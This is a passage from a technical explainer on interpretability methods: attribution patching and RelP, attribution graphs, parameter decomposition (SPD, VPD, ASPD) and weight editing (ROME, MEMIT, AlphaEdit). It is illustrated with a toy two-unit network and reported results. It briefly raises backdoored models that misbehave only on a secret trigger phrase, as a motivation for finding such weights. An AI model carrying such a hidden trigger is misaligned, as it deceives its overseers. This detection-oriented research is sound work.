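RelP follows a straight line from the current point through the origin, so it is exact when the new value is zero. It is less accurate for the larger change, but still much better than the gradient. With a ReLU, RelP's coefficient equals the gradient, so RelP would have the same errors as attribution patching in the two-unit network.

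To test RelP, Rezaei Jafari and colleagues used 100 pairs of prompts about who received an object, with the names swapped within each pair. They patched eight models and measured how well each method's scores correlated with the true effects. The table shows the results for four of the models.

| Model | Method | Residual stream | Attention outputs | MLP outputs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 small | Attribution patching | 0.753 | 0.979 | 0.195 |
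| GPT-2 small | RelP | 0.968 | 0.962 | 0.992 |
| GPT-2 large | Attribution patching | 0.740 | 0.461 | 0.006 |
| GPT-2 large | RelP | 0.853 | 0.965 | 0.956 |
| Gemma 2 2B | Attribution patching | 0.391 | 0.942 | 0.910 |
| Gemma 2 2B | RelP | 0.769 | 0.956 | 0.952 |
| Qwen2 7B | Attribution patching | 0.230 | 0.395 | 0.471 |
| Qwen2 7B | RelP | 0.549 | 0.569 | 0.622 |

RelP did better in 23 of the 24 comparisons across the eight models. Its weakest results were on Qwen2 7B, the largest model, so its near-perfect correlations on GPT-2 may not carry over to larger systems. The prompts also all came from one simple task.

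Results depend heavily on the choice of LRP rules. Poupart compared several sets of rules on GPT-2 and found that only those close to the gradient tracked activation patching (which one sentence in the paper calls "attribution patching"). Adding an attention rule that Rezaei Jafari and colleagues describe but did not use in their experiments also changed RelP's results.

Poupart notes that the rules used in RelP correct unreliable gradients but, unlike traditional LRP rules, don't conserve relevance from layer to layer. This makes sense, because dividing up an output is a different task from predicting a change. The αβ rule, for example, conserves relevance but gave x2 a score with the wrong sign on input A.

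### Heatmaps for a single concept

Attribution can also pass through an internal concept on its way to the input. Concept relevance propagation, which Reduan Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2022, does this in three steps:

1. Choose a unit or channel that stands for a concept, such as stripes.
2. Pass relevance back from the output to that layer, and discard everything except the chosen unit's share.
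3. Pass this share back to the input as usual.

The resulting heatmap shows which parts of the input contributed to the output through that concept. In the earlier LRP calculation for input A, keeping only h1's share gives (3, 1) and keeping only h2's gives (6, −2), so x2 contributes positively through h1 and negatively through h2.

The method combines a latent step, which finds the concept, with an attribution step. If the chosen unit doesn't represent stripes, the heatmap will be wrong even with perfect attribution.

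Poupart extended the method from single channels to concept directions found by a probe, weighting each channel by its role in the TCAV score. In a test on the image classifier VGG16, Poupart replaced the highest-scoring pixels with the image's average colour and measured how much the probe's estimate for "striped" changed. The new scores were more faithful to the concept than the alternatives. However, the heatmaps did not clearly show where the concept appeared, so scores that predict a probe's response may still be hard for a person to use.

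### Attribution graphs

An attribution graph shows how features inside a model influence one another on a particular prompt. It belongs to what Barez and colleagues call circuit discovery with replacement models. Building one takes four steps:

1. Train transcoders to imitate the model's MLP layers with sparse features.
2. Run the prompt and record which features are active. Add error terms for whatever the transcoders fail to reproduce.
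3. Hold the attention weights and normalisation factors at their values for this prompt. Each feature then affects later features' inputs linearly, except where the path passes through another feature.
4. Calculate the strength of each connection and remove the weak ones.

The strength of a connection is the earlier feature's activation multiplied by how much each unit of that activation changes the later feature's input. For example, if the earlier feature has activation 2 and each unit adds 1.5, the connection has strength 3. If another feature contributes 1.5 and the error term contributes 0.5, the later feature's total input is 5.

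These contributions add up exactly, but they may not predict the effect of an intervention. Removing the first feature would lower the later feature's input from 5 to 2. If the later feature activates only above 3, it would switch off completely, even though the graph attributes only 60% of its input to the first feature. The graph also cannot show why the model attended to one token rather than another, because the attention weights are fixed.

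Rezaei Jafari and colleagues studied a related method that scores sparse autoencoder features directly, using the 70-million-parameter Pythia model and sentences that test subject-verb agreement. About 100 features accounted for most of the model's performance, whereas it took roughly 1,500 neurons to account for half. But removing the residual stream's error terms severely damaged performance, so the features that researchers could label were not enough to reproduce the behaviour. RelP found circuits about as good as those from integrated gradients, which needed 10 steps.

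### Scores for sparse features

In *Evaluating the Causal Faithfulness of SHAP as a Candidate Attribution Method* (2026), Xie and Al-Moubayed tested whether attribution scores predict the effects of changing sparse features. They used film reviews, GPT-2 small and a sparse autoencoder with 32,768 features. They trained two probes to predict a review's sentiment from the features, then used SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input to score each feature's contribution to the probes' predictions.

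Next, they steered each of 116 features at the last token and measured how the model's preference for "wonderful" over "awful" changed. The table shows rank correlations between the scores and these changes, either ignoring whether an effect is positive or negative ("size") or taking the sign into account ("direction").

| Probe | Scores | Size | Direction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | SHAP, integrated gradients and gradient times input (identical here) | 0.256 | −0.054 |
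| Linear | Probe weights | 0.096 | 0.410 |
| Small neural network | SHAP | 0.279 | −0.157 |
| Small neural network | Integrated gradients | 0.278 | −0.046 |
| Small neural network | Gradient times input | 0.197 | −0.031 |

SHAP and integrated gradients weakly indicated which features had large effects, but none of the three methods predicted the direction of those effects. For the neural network probe, the methods agreed with each other much more closely, with correlations between 0.42 and 0.80. As with input attribution, agreement between methods is poor evidence that they are right.

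Part of the problem was that the scores in the table are averages over many reviews. Scores for individual reviews predicted direction somewhat better. When Xie and Al-Moubayed included only active features, the average correlation for the linear probe was 0.144 with individual scores and −0.311 with averaged ones.

They also edited sentences so that they knew where the sentiment had changed. The scores identified the affected features fairly well after an insertion (AUROC 0.792) but were close to chance after a deletion (0.520), probably because these methods multiply by a feature's distance from its usual value. Most sparse features are usually at or near zero, so a feature that has just disappeared gets almost no score.

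The scores in this experiment explain a probe's prediction, but the interventions measure GPT-2's own output. A low correlation could therefore mean that the attribution methods failed, or that the probe relied on features GPT-2 doesn't use. The results are a reason not to treat a probe's explanation as the model's, but they are weaker evidence about attribution patching, which takes gradients from the model's own output.

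### Direct contributions in reward models

*reward-lens* tested a simpler score on two reward models, which rate chatbot answers. Like a language model's logits, the rating includes a direct contribution from each attention and MLP layer. The study ranked 64 layers by the size of this contribution and compared the ranking with the results of activation patching.

The mean rank correlation was −0.256 for one model and −0.027 for the other. In one example, the last MLP layer had the largest direct contribution, 5.60, but almost no patching effect, while the first MLP layer had a patching effect of 30.31.

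A direct contribution leaves out effects that pass through later layers, which explains the first layer's result, since everything after that layer depends on its output. Attribution patching includes these effects because the gradient also passes through the later layers, so the study does not show that attribution patching fails.

The paper suggests that parallel paths compensate for changes to late MLP layers, but this doesn't easily explain the result for the last layer, which is followed only by the final normalisation and the reward calculation. Perhaps that layer contributed about the same amount to both answers, in which case swapping its activations would change little. The correlations are also uncertain, because each mean comes from just three pairs of answers.

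### Testing whole circuits

The tests so far compare scores with the effects of changing one component at a time. Mueller, Geiger and colleagues (2025), in *MIB*, the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark, tested whether the highest-scoring parts work together. They keep a fraction of the model's edges, chosen by a method's scores, and replace the rest with activations from a different input. The faithfulness of the resulting circuit C is

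f(C) = (m(C) − m(∅)) / (m(N) − m(∅))

where m is the logit difference, N is the full model and ∅ is the model with every component replaced. A value of 1 means that the circuit matches the full model. A circuit can score above 1 if it leaves out components that work against the correct answer.

Mueller and colleagues measured faithfulness at ten circuit sizes, from 0.1% of the edges to all of them. They reported the area under the faithfulness curve, which is larger for circuits that perform well, and the area between the curve and 1, which is smaller for circuits that behave more like the full model. The tasks were arithmetic, two kinds of multiple-choice question, and choosing which of the names already mentioned completes a sentence. The models ranged from GPT-2 small to an 8-billion-parameter Llama model.

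Attribution methods and mask optimisation, which trains a model to choose the components to keep, did best on the benchmark. This is good evidence that gradient scores can find useful circuits, even though they ignore interactions between components. *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (2025) reports further gains, in a competition built on the benchmark, from combining several methods and filtering out components with unstable contributions.

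These rankings also depend on what the test substitutes for the activations of removed components. Seth and colleagues warn that switching between zeros, averages and activations from another input can reverse the order of the methods. Researchers should therefore check that a circuit holds up under more than one kind of replacement.

### When the shortcut is good enough

Nanda recommends attribution patching for small activations, such as the outputs of individual attention heads, but not for the residual stream. Replacing a large activation is more likely to take the network beyond the range where a linear estimate is accurate, and layer normalisation makes this worse. Treating the normalisation factor as constant can help.

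Large components are also the easiest to patch directly, because a model has few of them. The estimate is most useful for neurons, individual heads and connections between them, where exhaustive patching would take too much compute. But because correlations were low for Qwen2 7B, researchers should check a sample of scores on each new model, even for attention and MLP outputs.

For a single pair of prompts, Kramár and colleagues recommend AtP\*. For many pairs, they recommend plain attribution patching for neurons and the version with recomputed attention weights for attention components. In either case, researchers can patch the highest-scoring components to confirm their effects, then patch random groups of the remaining components to estimate how large any missed effects might be. The second check matters when researchers want to show that a model has no other important route to an answer.

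Like real patching, the shortcut misses any component that has the same value on both inputs, as h1 does on A and B.

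## Reading weights: circuits, feature connections and parameter decomposition

Patching, probing and attribution all run the model on chosen inputs, so they reveal only what those inputs trigger. If a model misbehaves only when a prompt contains a secret phrase, its activations on every other prompt may look ordinary. But the weights that cause the misbehaviour are present whatever the prompt, so a researcher might be able to find them without guessing the phrase.

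In the two-unit network, multiplying the weights along each route and adding up the routes gives a single weight from each input to the output:

x1: 1·1 + 2·1 = 3

x2: 1·1 + 2·(−1) = −1

The result, (3, −1), equals the gradient at input A. At B, where h2 is inactive, the gradient is (1, 1). Reading weights this way assumes that the network uses the connections found in them, which is the main assumption of weight-based methods. We could list both cases in such a small network, but a layer with thousands of hidden units has far too many combinations of active and inactive units to list. Most weight-based methods therefore still use data, either to train the parts they describe or to check them.

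### Query-key and output-value circuits

Attention heads suit this approach better than MLP layers because much of a head's work is plain matrix multiplication. A head compares the vector x_t at the current position with the vector x_s at an earlier one, using a query matrix and a key matrix:

score = (W_Q·x_t) · (W_K·x_s) = x_tᵀ·(W_Qᵀ·W_K)·x_s

An attention head's query and key matrices affect the attention score only through their product, W_QK, which researchers call the query-key circuit. The value and output matrices likewise combine into the output-value circuit, W_OV = W_O·W_V, which determines what information the head moves.

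Suppose the residual stream has only two numbers per position, with W_Q = (1, 0), W_K = (0, 1), W_V = (0, 1) and W_O a column containing 2 and 0. The score is the first number at the current position times the second number at the earlier position. The head doubles that second number, scales it by the attention fraction and adds it to the first number at the current position. We can work this out without running the head on any text.

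A researcher can express W_QK in terms of tokens by multiplying it by the embedding matrix on both sides, which gives a score for every pair. This works best in the first layer, where the residual stream contains only embeddings. Many recent models rotate queries and keys by an angle that depends on position, so W_QK differs for each distance between tokens.

Even when a token's score is known exactly, the attention it gets also depends on the other tokens' scores, because the softmax normalizes them together. A token with a score of 5 gets 99% of the attention if the only other token scores 0, but less than 1% if the other token scores 10.

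### Connections between transcoder features

MLP layers are harder to read because of their nonlinear units. A transcoder, the sparse stand-in for an MLP layer, makes the connections between layers easier to calculate. Each of its features has an encoder vector e and a decoder vector d, as in a sparse autoencoder. The direct contribution of an earlier feature i to a later feature j, which attribution graphs also use, is

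a_i · (d_i · e_j)

The strength a_i depends on the input, but d_i · e_j depends only on the weights, so researchers can compute it for every pair of features without running the model. For example, if d_i is (2, 1) and e_j is (1, −1), the connection has weight 1.

Many of these weights are meaningless, because superposition makes unrelated features overlap slightly and some connected features may never be active together. *Circuit Insights* describes how Ameisen and colleagues tried to remove this interference by averaging contributions over a dataset. The averages often differed greatly from the raw weights, so the results depended on the choice of text.

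WeightLens, a method from the same paper, instead keeps only the strongest connections and tests them. It works through the layers in order, describing each feature by the tokens that activate it:

1. Compare the feature's encoder vector with every token's embedding, and keep the tokens whose scores are extreme outliers.
2. Find earlier features with unusually strong connections to this one, and add the tokens that describe them.
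3. Run each candidate token through the model, and discard those that don't activate the feature.

WeightLens needs neither a text dataset nor a language model to write the descriptions. It still relies on transcoders that other researchers trained on activations, and its third step runs the model being interpreted.

*Circuit Insights* compared WeightLens with methods that describe a feature from the texts that activate it, using about 250 features per layer of Gemma 2 2B. Clarity measures whether the feature activates on new texts that a language model writes from the description. WeightLens generally scored higher on clarity than the activation-based methods, whose descriptions tended to be too general. But it scored lower on purity, which measures whether the feature stays inactive on texts that don't match the description. A list of tokens can score well on clarity even if it leaves out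 the contexts in which the feature activates.

WeightLens produced descriptions that passed its own test for 58.8% of features in GPT-2 small, 32.7% in Gemma 2 2B and 25.4% in Llama 3.2 1B. These were probably the easier features, since activation-based descriptions also scored poorly on the rest. The method did worst in the middle layers of Gemma and Llama, where many features depend on context.

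Input tokens can also give the wrong impression of what a feature does. One Gemma feature activates on words such as "on", but its main effect is to produce phrases like "the basis of". The researchers found this by tracing the feature's influence on generated text, which again required data.

### Writing a weight matrix as a sum

A transcoder is a different network from the layer it replaces, so it may compute a similar output in a different way. Parameter decomposition works on the original weights instead. It aims to write them as a sum of simple components, most of which are unnecessary on any one input.

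The first weight matrix of the two-unit network has rows (1, 1) and (1, −1). The table shows three ways to write it as a sum of two simpler matrices, or components. A component counts as needed if reducing it by any amount changes the output.

| Split | First component (rows) | Second component (rows) | Needed on A | Needed on B | Needed on (2, 3) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By hidden unit | (1, 1), (0, 0) | (0, 0), (1, −1) | 2 | 1 | 1 |
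| By input | (1, 0), (1, 0) | (0, 1), (0, −1) | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| Mixed | (0.6, −0.2), (1.2, −0.4) | (0.4, 1.2), (−0.2, −0.6) | 1 | 1 | 2 |

If A and B were the whole dataset, the mixed split would be better because it needs only one component on each input. On B, its first component contributes nothing. On A, its second component raises h1 by 2.4 and lowers h2 by 1.2, and these changes cancel in the output. But on the input (2, 3), the mixed split needs both components, while the split by hidden unit needs only one.

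For positive inputs, the split by hidden unit needs two components when x1 is larger and one when x2 is larger. The mixed split needs almost exactly the reverse. On a dataset with equal numbers of both kinds of input, the two splits would tie. The best decomposition therefore depends on the data, and there may be more than one.

### APD and SPD: from full-size components to rank-one pieces

In early 2025, Dan Braun and colleagues introduced attribution-based parameter decomposition (APD), which splits a network's weights into components. APD uses gradients to estimate how much each component matters for an input, then runs the network with only the k highest-scoring components and trains them to reproduce the original output. Other losses push the components to add up to the original weights and keep each one simple.

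*Stochastic Parameter Decomposition* (Bushnaq, Braun and Sharkey, 2025) describes three obstacles to using APD on larger models. Every component takes as much memory as the whole network. The researcher has to choose k in advance, and the results are very sensitive to it. Gradient estimates are often wrong, and when they are, APD trains the wrong components.

Their replacement, SPD, splits each weight matrix into rank-one matrices called subcomponents:

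W ≈ Σ_c u_c·v_cᵀ

A subcomponent reads its input along one direction, v, and writes its output along another, u. A matrix can have more subcomponents than rows or columns, so SPD can separate computations that share dimensions.

For each input, small extra networks predict the causal importance g of every subcomponent, from 0 (not needed) to 1 (fully needed). SPD then multiplies each subcomponent by a random factor:

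m = g + (1 − g)·r, with r drawn evenly between 0 and 1

A subcomponent with an importance of 1 stays unchanged, while one with an importance of 0 can be anywhere between absent and fully present. Testing partial removal matters because complete removal can be misleading. In the split by input, deleting the second component leaves the output for (1, 2) at its correct value of 3, but halving that component changes the output to 2.

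Training balances several losses:

- The faithfulness loss is the mean squared difference between the original weights and the sum of the subcomponents.
- The reconstruction loss measures how far the output moves when the random factors are applied. A second version applies them to one layer at a time, which makes training less noisy.
- The minimality loss adds up g^p over all subcomponents, for some positive power p, which pushes the predicted importances towards zero.

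Bushnaq and colleagues tested SPD only on toy models whose mechanisms they believed they knew. One model stored five features in two dimensions. SPD could use 20 subcomponents, but it found the right five and left the others close to zero. The directions of these five matched the correct ones almost perfectly, and their lengths averaged 0.993 of the correct values, compared with about 0.9 for APD.

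A harder model used 50 neurons to compute 100 functions. SPD split the input matrix into 100 subcomponents, one for each function, but treated the output matrix as a single unit. APD had split the output matrix into 100 components, which Bushnaq and colleagues attribute to a poor choice of k. A poorly chosen setting can easily create apparent structure in SPD too. When the minimality penalty was too high, SPD also split the output matrix. Its results for models with several layers also varied with the random starting point.

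### VPD on a language model

*Interpreting Language Model Parameters* (Bushnaq et al., 2026) extended this approach to a four-layer language model with 67 million parameters. Its method, adversarial parameter decomposition (VPD), adds a search for the combinations of removals that damage the output most, always leaving the important subcomponents in place.

The search is meant to rule out decompositions that work like a lookup table, with a separate component for every training text that reproduces the model's output on that text. Such a decomposition would explain nothing about the model, but it would score perfectly on a test that removed all the other components at once. Leaving some of the other components partly in place would usually make the output wrong.

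VPD's total loss is

L = β1·L_adversarial + β2·L_random + β3·L_importance + β4·L_frequency + β5·L_remainder

The first two terms measure the damage from the worst removals found and from random ones. The third pushes importances towards zero, as in SPD. The last limits the size of the remainder, which is the part of the original weights that the subcomponents don't cover.

The frequency term discourages subcomponents that perform several unrelated functions. Up to a constant factor, a subcomponent needed on s tokens adds s·log₂(1 + s) to the term. If two functions are each needed on a different set of 100 tokens, a single subcomponent that performs both adds about 1,530, while two separate subcomponents add about 1,332 in total.

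Predicting which subcomponents matter requires a separate network. The dimensions in the paper imply that this network's transformer layers have about 400 million parameters, six times as many as the whole model under study.

The final decomposition had about 10,000 active subcomponents across 24 weight matrices. An average of 205 subcomponents were needed at each token. The next table shows how well the model predicted text with different subcomponents in place. The last column gives the share of its total training compute that the original model had used when it had the same loss.

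| Subcomponents in place | Loss | Equivalent share of training |
|---|---|---|
| Original model | 2.71 | 100% |
| All subcomponents, without the remainder | 2.72 | 82.4% |
| Random partial removal of unneeded ones | 2.84 | 26.9% |
| Only those with importance above 0 | 2.94 | 11.8% |
| Only those with importance above 0.5 | 3.02 | 8.0% |

The 205 subcomponents therefore account for much of the model's behaviour, but with only those in place, the model predicts text about as well as it did 12% of the way through training.

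In a test where a language model had to find the odd one out among texts that activated a subcomponent, VPD did about as well as ordinary transcoders, once the researchers ignored importances below 0.1. When they varied the number of available subcomponents from half to four times the original, VPD used between 6,500 and 7,000, whereas the number of active transcoder features grew almost in line with the size of the dictionary. Many of the new transcoder features were split versions of old ones.

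VPD also had a lower loss than transcoders for the same number of active parts when each method used its standard training. This advantage disappeared when the transcoders were trained on the model's final output, as VPD is.

The clearest new finding was that each query and key subcomponent in the second attention layer spanned more than one head. One query subcomponent and one key subcomponent, each needed on more than 96% of tokens, interacted strongly at short distances in several heads, so studying one head at a time would reveal only part of this mechanism. Removing the query subcomponent greatly reduced attention to recent tokens, while removing others had little effect.

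Another example shows why the choice of removal test matters. After "< u , v", the model gives the closing bracket ">" a probability of 0.547. Removing the second attention layer's output subcomponents in the relevant circuit cuts this to 0.015. But if everything judged unimportant has already been removed, the same removal leaves the probability at almost 1, so the layer seems irrelevant. Searching for a circuit with this more lenient test produced a graph of only 14 subcomponents, which failed completely under adversarial removals.

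### How far to trust the components

VPD's components are robust only to a limited search for harmful removals. After 20 steps of this search, the KL divergence between the original and altered predictions was 0.83, where 0 means identical. After 320 steps it was 40.2. Removing some combinations of supposedly unimportant subcomponents therefore changes the predictions a great deal.

Bushnaq and colleagues would like more robustness but don't think it should be complete, because a strong enough search can exploit random noise in parts of the network that do nothing useful. They have no principled way to decide how much robustness is enough, but suggest requiring it for the removals researchers are likely to make.

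They also ran VPD with different random seeds and matched each subcomponent with the most similar one in another run. The average cosine similarity was only 0.28, where 1 means identical, although untrained subcomponents scored 0.01. Taken separately, the read and write directions averaged 0.52 and 0.48, compared with 0.81 for ordinary transcoders trained on a single layer.

Bushnaq and colleagues suggest that a network may have many equally good decompositions. The two-unit network shows that this is possible, but the low similarity could also mean that training did not find a good decomposition. In either case, finding a subcomponent in a single run is weak evidence that it is a basic part of the model.

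Some subcomponents also had two unrelated functions, one when their activation was strongly positive and the other when it was strongly negative. Cammarata avoids a similar problem with neurons by counting positive and negative activations separately.

### Tying weight components to activation features

Cao, Pruinelli and Thai (2026), in *Weights Read and Write Features*, use activations to narrow down the possible decompositions. Their method, ASPD, trains a sparse dictionary of activation features together with the weight components, and pairs each feature with one component. If feature c is active, g_c is 1 and its component is switched on. Otherwise g_c is 0. For an input x, the components' combined output is

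ŷ = Σ_c g_c·(v_c · x)·u_c

Training makes ŷ match the output of the weight matrix, and the features must also reconstruct the model's activations. VPD learns mainly from changes in the final prediction, which is a less direct signal for a matrix with many layers above it.

Cao and colleagues compared methods on one matrix from each of three models: an MLP matrix in GPT-2 small, another in Gemma 2 2B, and an attention output matrix in layer 17 of Qwen-3-8B. They trained every decomposition on 2 billion tokens. Guessing scores 0.20 on the odd-one-out test. In the editing test, they removed the components that most affected a chosen feature and measured how much of the resulting change fell on that feature. A score of 1 means the edit was no more precise than removing random components.

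| Method | Odd one out: GPT-2 | Odd one out: Gemma | Odd one out: Qwen | Editing: GPT-2 | Editing: Gemma | Editing: Qwen |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ASPD | 0.68 | 0.62 | 0.57 | 3.1 | 2.7 | 6.7 |
| Transcoder | 0.54 | 0.29 | 0.60 | 3.0 | 4.3 | 2.5 |
| VPD | 0.37 | 0.20 | 0.22 | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.9 |

ASPD produced interpretable components in all three models. VPD was at or near chance on the two larger ones, even after Cao and colleagues ignored low importances. The comparison may understate what VPD can do, because these runs decomposed one matrix at a time, whereas the original VPD work decomposed a whole model together.

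The table includes a row for transcoders because Cao and colleagues show that a transcoder fits their formula, with its encoder vectors as the directions v and its decoder vectors as the directions u. By this definition, transcoders are a form of parameter decomposition. In ASPD, unlike in a transcoder, each component can read along a different direction from the one that detects its feature.

ASPD drops the original requirement that the components add up to the weight matrix. Its losses only require them to approximate what the matrix does to typical activations, so subtracting a component from the matrix may remove something that was never a separate part of it. Cao and colleagues tried adding a loss for this requirement to the transcoder version, but left it out because most of the version's scores fell.

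GPT-2 small was the only model they decomposed in full, into 442,368 components across 72 matrices. They used these components to study how the model predicts who receives an object in a sentence about John and Mary. Removing one query component and one key component strongly reduced a head's attention to the repeated name, as expected from earlier work on this circuit. Some components remained unclear or were too broad. For example, they hoped to find a component for "token after John" but found one for "token following a name".

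### Training models with fewer weights

Decomposition is necessary because individual weights in ordinary models are hard to interpret. In 2025, Leo Gao and colleagues instead trained transformers in which most weights are exactly zero. The remaining weights form small circuits that people can understand.

Marin-Llobet and Heimersheim (2026), in *Individual Parameters in Weight-Sparse Transformers Appear Interpretable*, studied the nonzero weights of these transformers one at a time. They set a weight to zero, found the tokens where the model's predictions changed most, and gave the contexts of those tokens to a language model, which wrote up to 100 short programs, each a guess at when the weight matters. For one weight, the affected contexts involved speech words such as "called" and "shouted".

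To test a guess, they removed the weight and restored it only where the program predicted it would matter:

recovery = 1 − (loss with the weight restored there − original loss) / (loss without the weight − original loss)

They also restored the weight only where the program predicted it would *not* matter, and called the share of the loss increase that this recovered the inverse. The guess's score is the smaller of recovery and 1 − inverse. Suppose removing a weight raises the loss by 0.010, restoring it in the predicted places leaves 0.002 of that rise, and restoring it everywhere else leaves 0.009. Recovery is then 0.8 and the inverse is 0.1, so the score is 0.8. To pass, a guess must score at least 0.75 and cover no more than half of all tokens.

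The table shows how many nonzero weights passed, first on the text used to write the guesses and then reliably across ten new samples.

| Model | Passed on the original text | Passed reliably on new text |
|---|---|---|
| Sparse model trained on Python code | 37.3% | 15.0% |
| Sparse model trained on simple stories | 21.4% | 9.6% |
| Dense model trained on the same stories | 13.2% | 1.5% |
| Pythia-70M, an ordinary dense model | 12.0% | 0.4% |

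The results on new text are a fairer measure than the higher range of 12% to 31% that the abstract gives for sparse models. Of the weights whose removal had the largest effects, about a quarter passed in the sparse models. Sparsity raised the rate about sixfold between the two story models, which is the most informative comparison because they share an architecture.

Most nonzero weights still failed the test, and the study covered only MLP layers. A description that passes the test predicts when a weight matters but doesn't explain what the weight contributes. The test also measures a weight's importance only on the text provided, so it would miss a weight that matters only after a secret phrase. Sparse training doesn't help interpret existing dense models.

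## Editing weights: rank-one edits, task vectors and pruning

A weight edit affects the model's computation on every input, unlike an activation patch, which affects only a single run. The goal is often narrow, such as correcting one outdated fact in a language model without changing anything else. This is hard because each weight helps compute many outputs.

Suppose we want to raise the two-unit network's output on input A from 8 to 10 by changing only the output weights, (1, 2). The hidden activations are (4, 2) on A and (4, 0) on B. The smallest change that works is proportional to A's activations:

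Δ = 2·(4, 2) / (4² + 2²) = (0.4, 0.2)

The new weights, (1.4, 2.2), give 10 on A, but they also raise the output on B from 4 to 5.6 because both inputs activate h1. Adding (0, 1) to the original weights instead gives (1, 3), which produces 10 on A and leaves the output on B at 4. This second edit still affects any other input that activates h2, such as (2, 1), where the output rises from 5 to 6.

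### How ROME writes a fact

ROME (Rank-One Model Editing) does the same kind of calculation inside a transformer. Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, treated the second matrix of an MLP layer as a store of keys and values. A key is the vector of hidden activations that goes into the matrix, and a value is the vector that comes out. In the two-unit network, A's key is (4, 2) and its value is 8. To make a model say that the Space Needle is in Paris, ROME takes four steps:

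1. Find a layer by causal tracing, which is activation patching with a noise-corrupted prompt. Add noise to the embeddings of "Space Needle" so that the model no longer completes "The Space Needle is in downtown" with "Seattle", then restore the clean activations in one place at a time to see which places bring the answer back.
2. Compute the key k. Put 50 short random texts in front of the subject, one at a time, and average the layer's hidden activations at the subject's last token.
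3. Compute the target value v. Use gradient descent to find an MLP output that makes the model predict "Paris", with a penalty for changing how it completes "Space Needle is a".
4. Change the matrix W so that k produces v, while disturbing the other stored pairs as little as possible.

If K and V hold the existing keys and values, the last step is a constrained least-squares problem:

minimise ‖W′K − V‖² subject to W′k = v

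The solution is

W′ = W + (v − Wk)·(C⁻¹k)ᵀ / (kᵀC⁻¹k), where C = KKᵀ

The added matrix has rank one, so its output depends on a single linear combination of the hidden activations. C is the uncentred covariance of the keys, which Meng and colleagues estimated from Wikipedia text. It measures how large existing keys tend to be along each direction, and multiplying by C⁻¹ shifts the update towards directions where they are smaller.

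In the example, suppose the existing keys are those of A and B. Then C has the rows (32, 8) and (8, 4), and C⁻¹k is (0, 0.5). The output has to rise by 2 and kᵀC⁻¹k is 1, so ROME adds 2·(0, 0.5) = (0, 1), which is the edit that protects B. If C were the identity matrix, the formula would give the plain update, (0.4, 0.2).

The update's simple rank-one structure also makes the edit traceable. *Tracing and Reversing Edits in LLMs* (2025) shows how to use this structure to identify the edited layer.

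Meng and colleagues chose to edit MLP layers because of their tracing results on 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. Adding noise lowered the probability of the right answer by 18.6 percentage points on average. Restoring the model's state at the subject's last token in layer 15 recovered 8.7 points. At that token, MLP outputs had a peak effect of 6.6 points, compared with 1.6 for attention. The noise may have exaggerated the role of these layers, since Zhang and Nanda later found much smaller peaks when they swapped words instead of adding noise.

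ROME's results were impressive for 2022. Meng and colleagues built CounterFact, a dataset of false statements, and used ROME to edit them into GPT-2 XL one at a time. The edited model gave the new answer a higher probability than the old one in 100% of cases, and in 96.4% of cases when they reworded the prompt. For similar subjects that the edit should not affect, the original answer remained more probable than the new one 75.4% of the time, compared with 78.1% before editing.

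Even then, the edits worked in only one direction. Changing the model's output about the Space Needle doesn't change its output when prompted for Seattle's iconic landmark, so that requires a second edit.

### Editing many facts: MEMIT and AlphaEdit

*Mass-Editing Memory in a Transformer* (2022) introduced MEMIT, which can make about 100 times as many edits as earlier methods. It spreads the changes over several layers and handles many facts together. If K₁ holds the keys of the new facts and R holds the differences between their target and current values, the update to a layer is

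Δ = R·K₁ᵀ·(C + K₁K₁ᵀ)⁻¹

*A Unified Framework for Model Editing* (2024) shows that ROME and MEMIT optimize the same objective, except that ROME matches the new value exactly and MEMIT fits it by least squares. With the C used above, MEMIT would add only (0, 0.5) and raise A's output to 9, halfway to the new value, because its objective also includes preserving A's old value of 8.

AlphaEdit, which Fang, Jiang and colleagues (2024) introduced in *AlphaEdit*, protects existing facts more strictly. It allows changes only in the null space of the protected keys, meaning the directions that have no effect on their outputs. A projection matrix P removes everything else from the update:

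minimise ‖(W + ΔP)K₁ − V₁‖² + ‖ΔP‖² + ‖ΔPK_p‖²

V₁ holds the target values and K_p holds the keys of facts from earlier edits. The three terms fit the new facts, keep the update small and protect the earlier edits. If B is the only protected input in the two-unit network, P removes the change to the first weight and keeps the change to the second. AlphaEdit's size penalty reduces the edit from (0, 1) to (0, 0.8), which brings A's output to 9.6.

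This protection works only if there are unused directions left. Suppose we also protect the input (3, 2), which has activations (5, 1) and output 7. Any change to the two weights then alters the output on B, on (3, 2) or on both, so AlphaEdit can't make the edit. ROME still can, but it changes the outputs on both B and (3, 2). With all three keys in C, it adds (−0.12, 1.24), which gives 10 on A, 3.52 on B and 7.64 on (3, 2).

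Real layers have the same problem. Fang and colleagues protected keys from 100,000 Wikipedia facts, far more than the layer has dimensions, so few directions were completely unused. They treated a direction as free if its eigenvalue in K₀K₀ᵀ was below 0.01, where K₀ holds the protected keys. The guarantee is therefore approximate, and it covers only what the sample represents.

After 2,000 edits to an 8-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, AlphaEdit had a success rate of 98.9% on CounterFact, compared with 65.7% for MEMIT. But its score on related facts that should have stayed the same fell from 89.5% to 67.9%, and MEMIT's fell to 51.6%.

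### Does tracing show where to edit?

ROME and MEMIT rest on the assumption that a fact is local enough to change by editing one layer or a few. Meng and colleagues found that, on average, their edits worked best at the token and roughly the layers that causal tracing had identified, and took this as confirmation. Hase, Bansal and colleagues (2023), in *Does Localization Inform Editing?*, tested whether causal tracing and editing success also agree for individual facts.

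"Does Localization Inform Editing?" used 652 facts that GPT-J, a 6-billion-parameter model, completed correctly. For each fact, it compared the causal tracing effect at a layer with how much a ROME edit at that layer raised the probability of a new answer. The correlation was close to zero at most layers and −0.13 at layer 6, ROME's default for this model. Many facts also seemed to be stored outside the layers that ROME and MEMIT normally edit, yet the edits still worked.

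The choice of layer alone explained 94.7% of the variation in edit success, and adding the tracing effect raised this to 94.8%. These figures need some care, because ROME's average score was above 96% at every layer tested except the last, which left little variation for tracing to explain. But Hase and colleagues found the same pattern with other editing methods and measures, including some where the layer explained much less of the variation.

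Further experiments used tasks that should have suited tracing better, such as erasing a fact or strengthening it. Tracing explained at most another 3.2% of the variation in editing success. The relationship was clearest when the model was trained to give the right answer despite a noisy subject, a task that closely resembles the tracing procedure. Even then, using one good layer for every fact worked better than choosing a layer for each fact by tracing.

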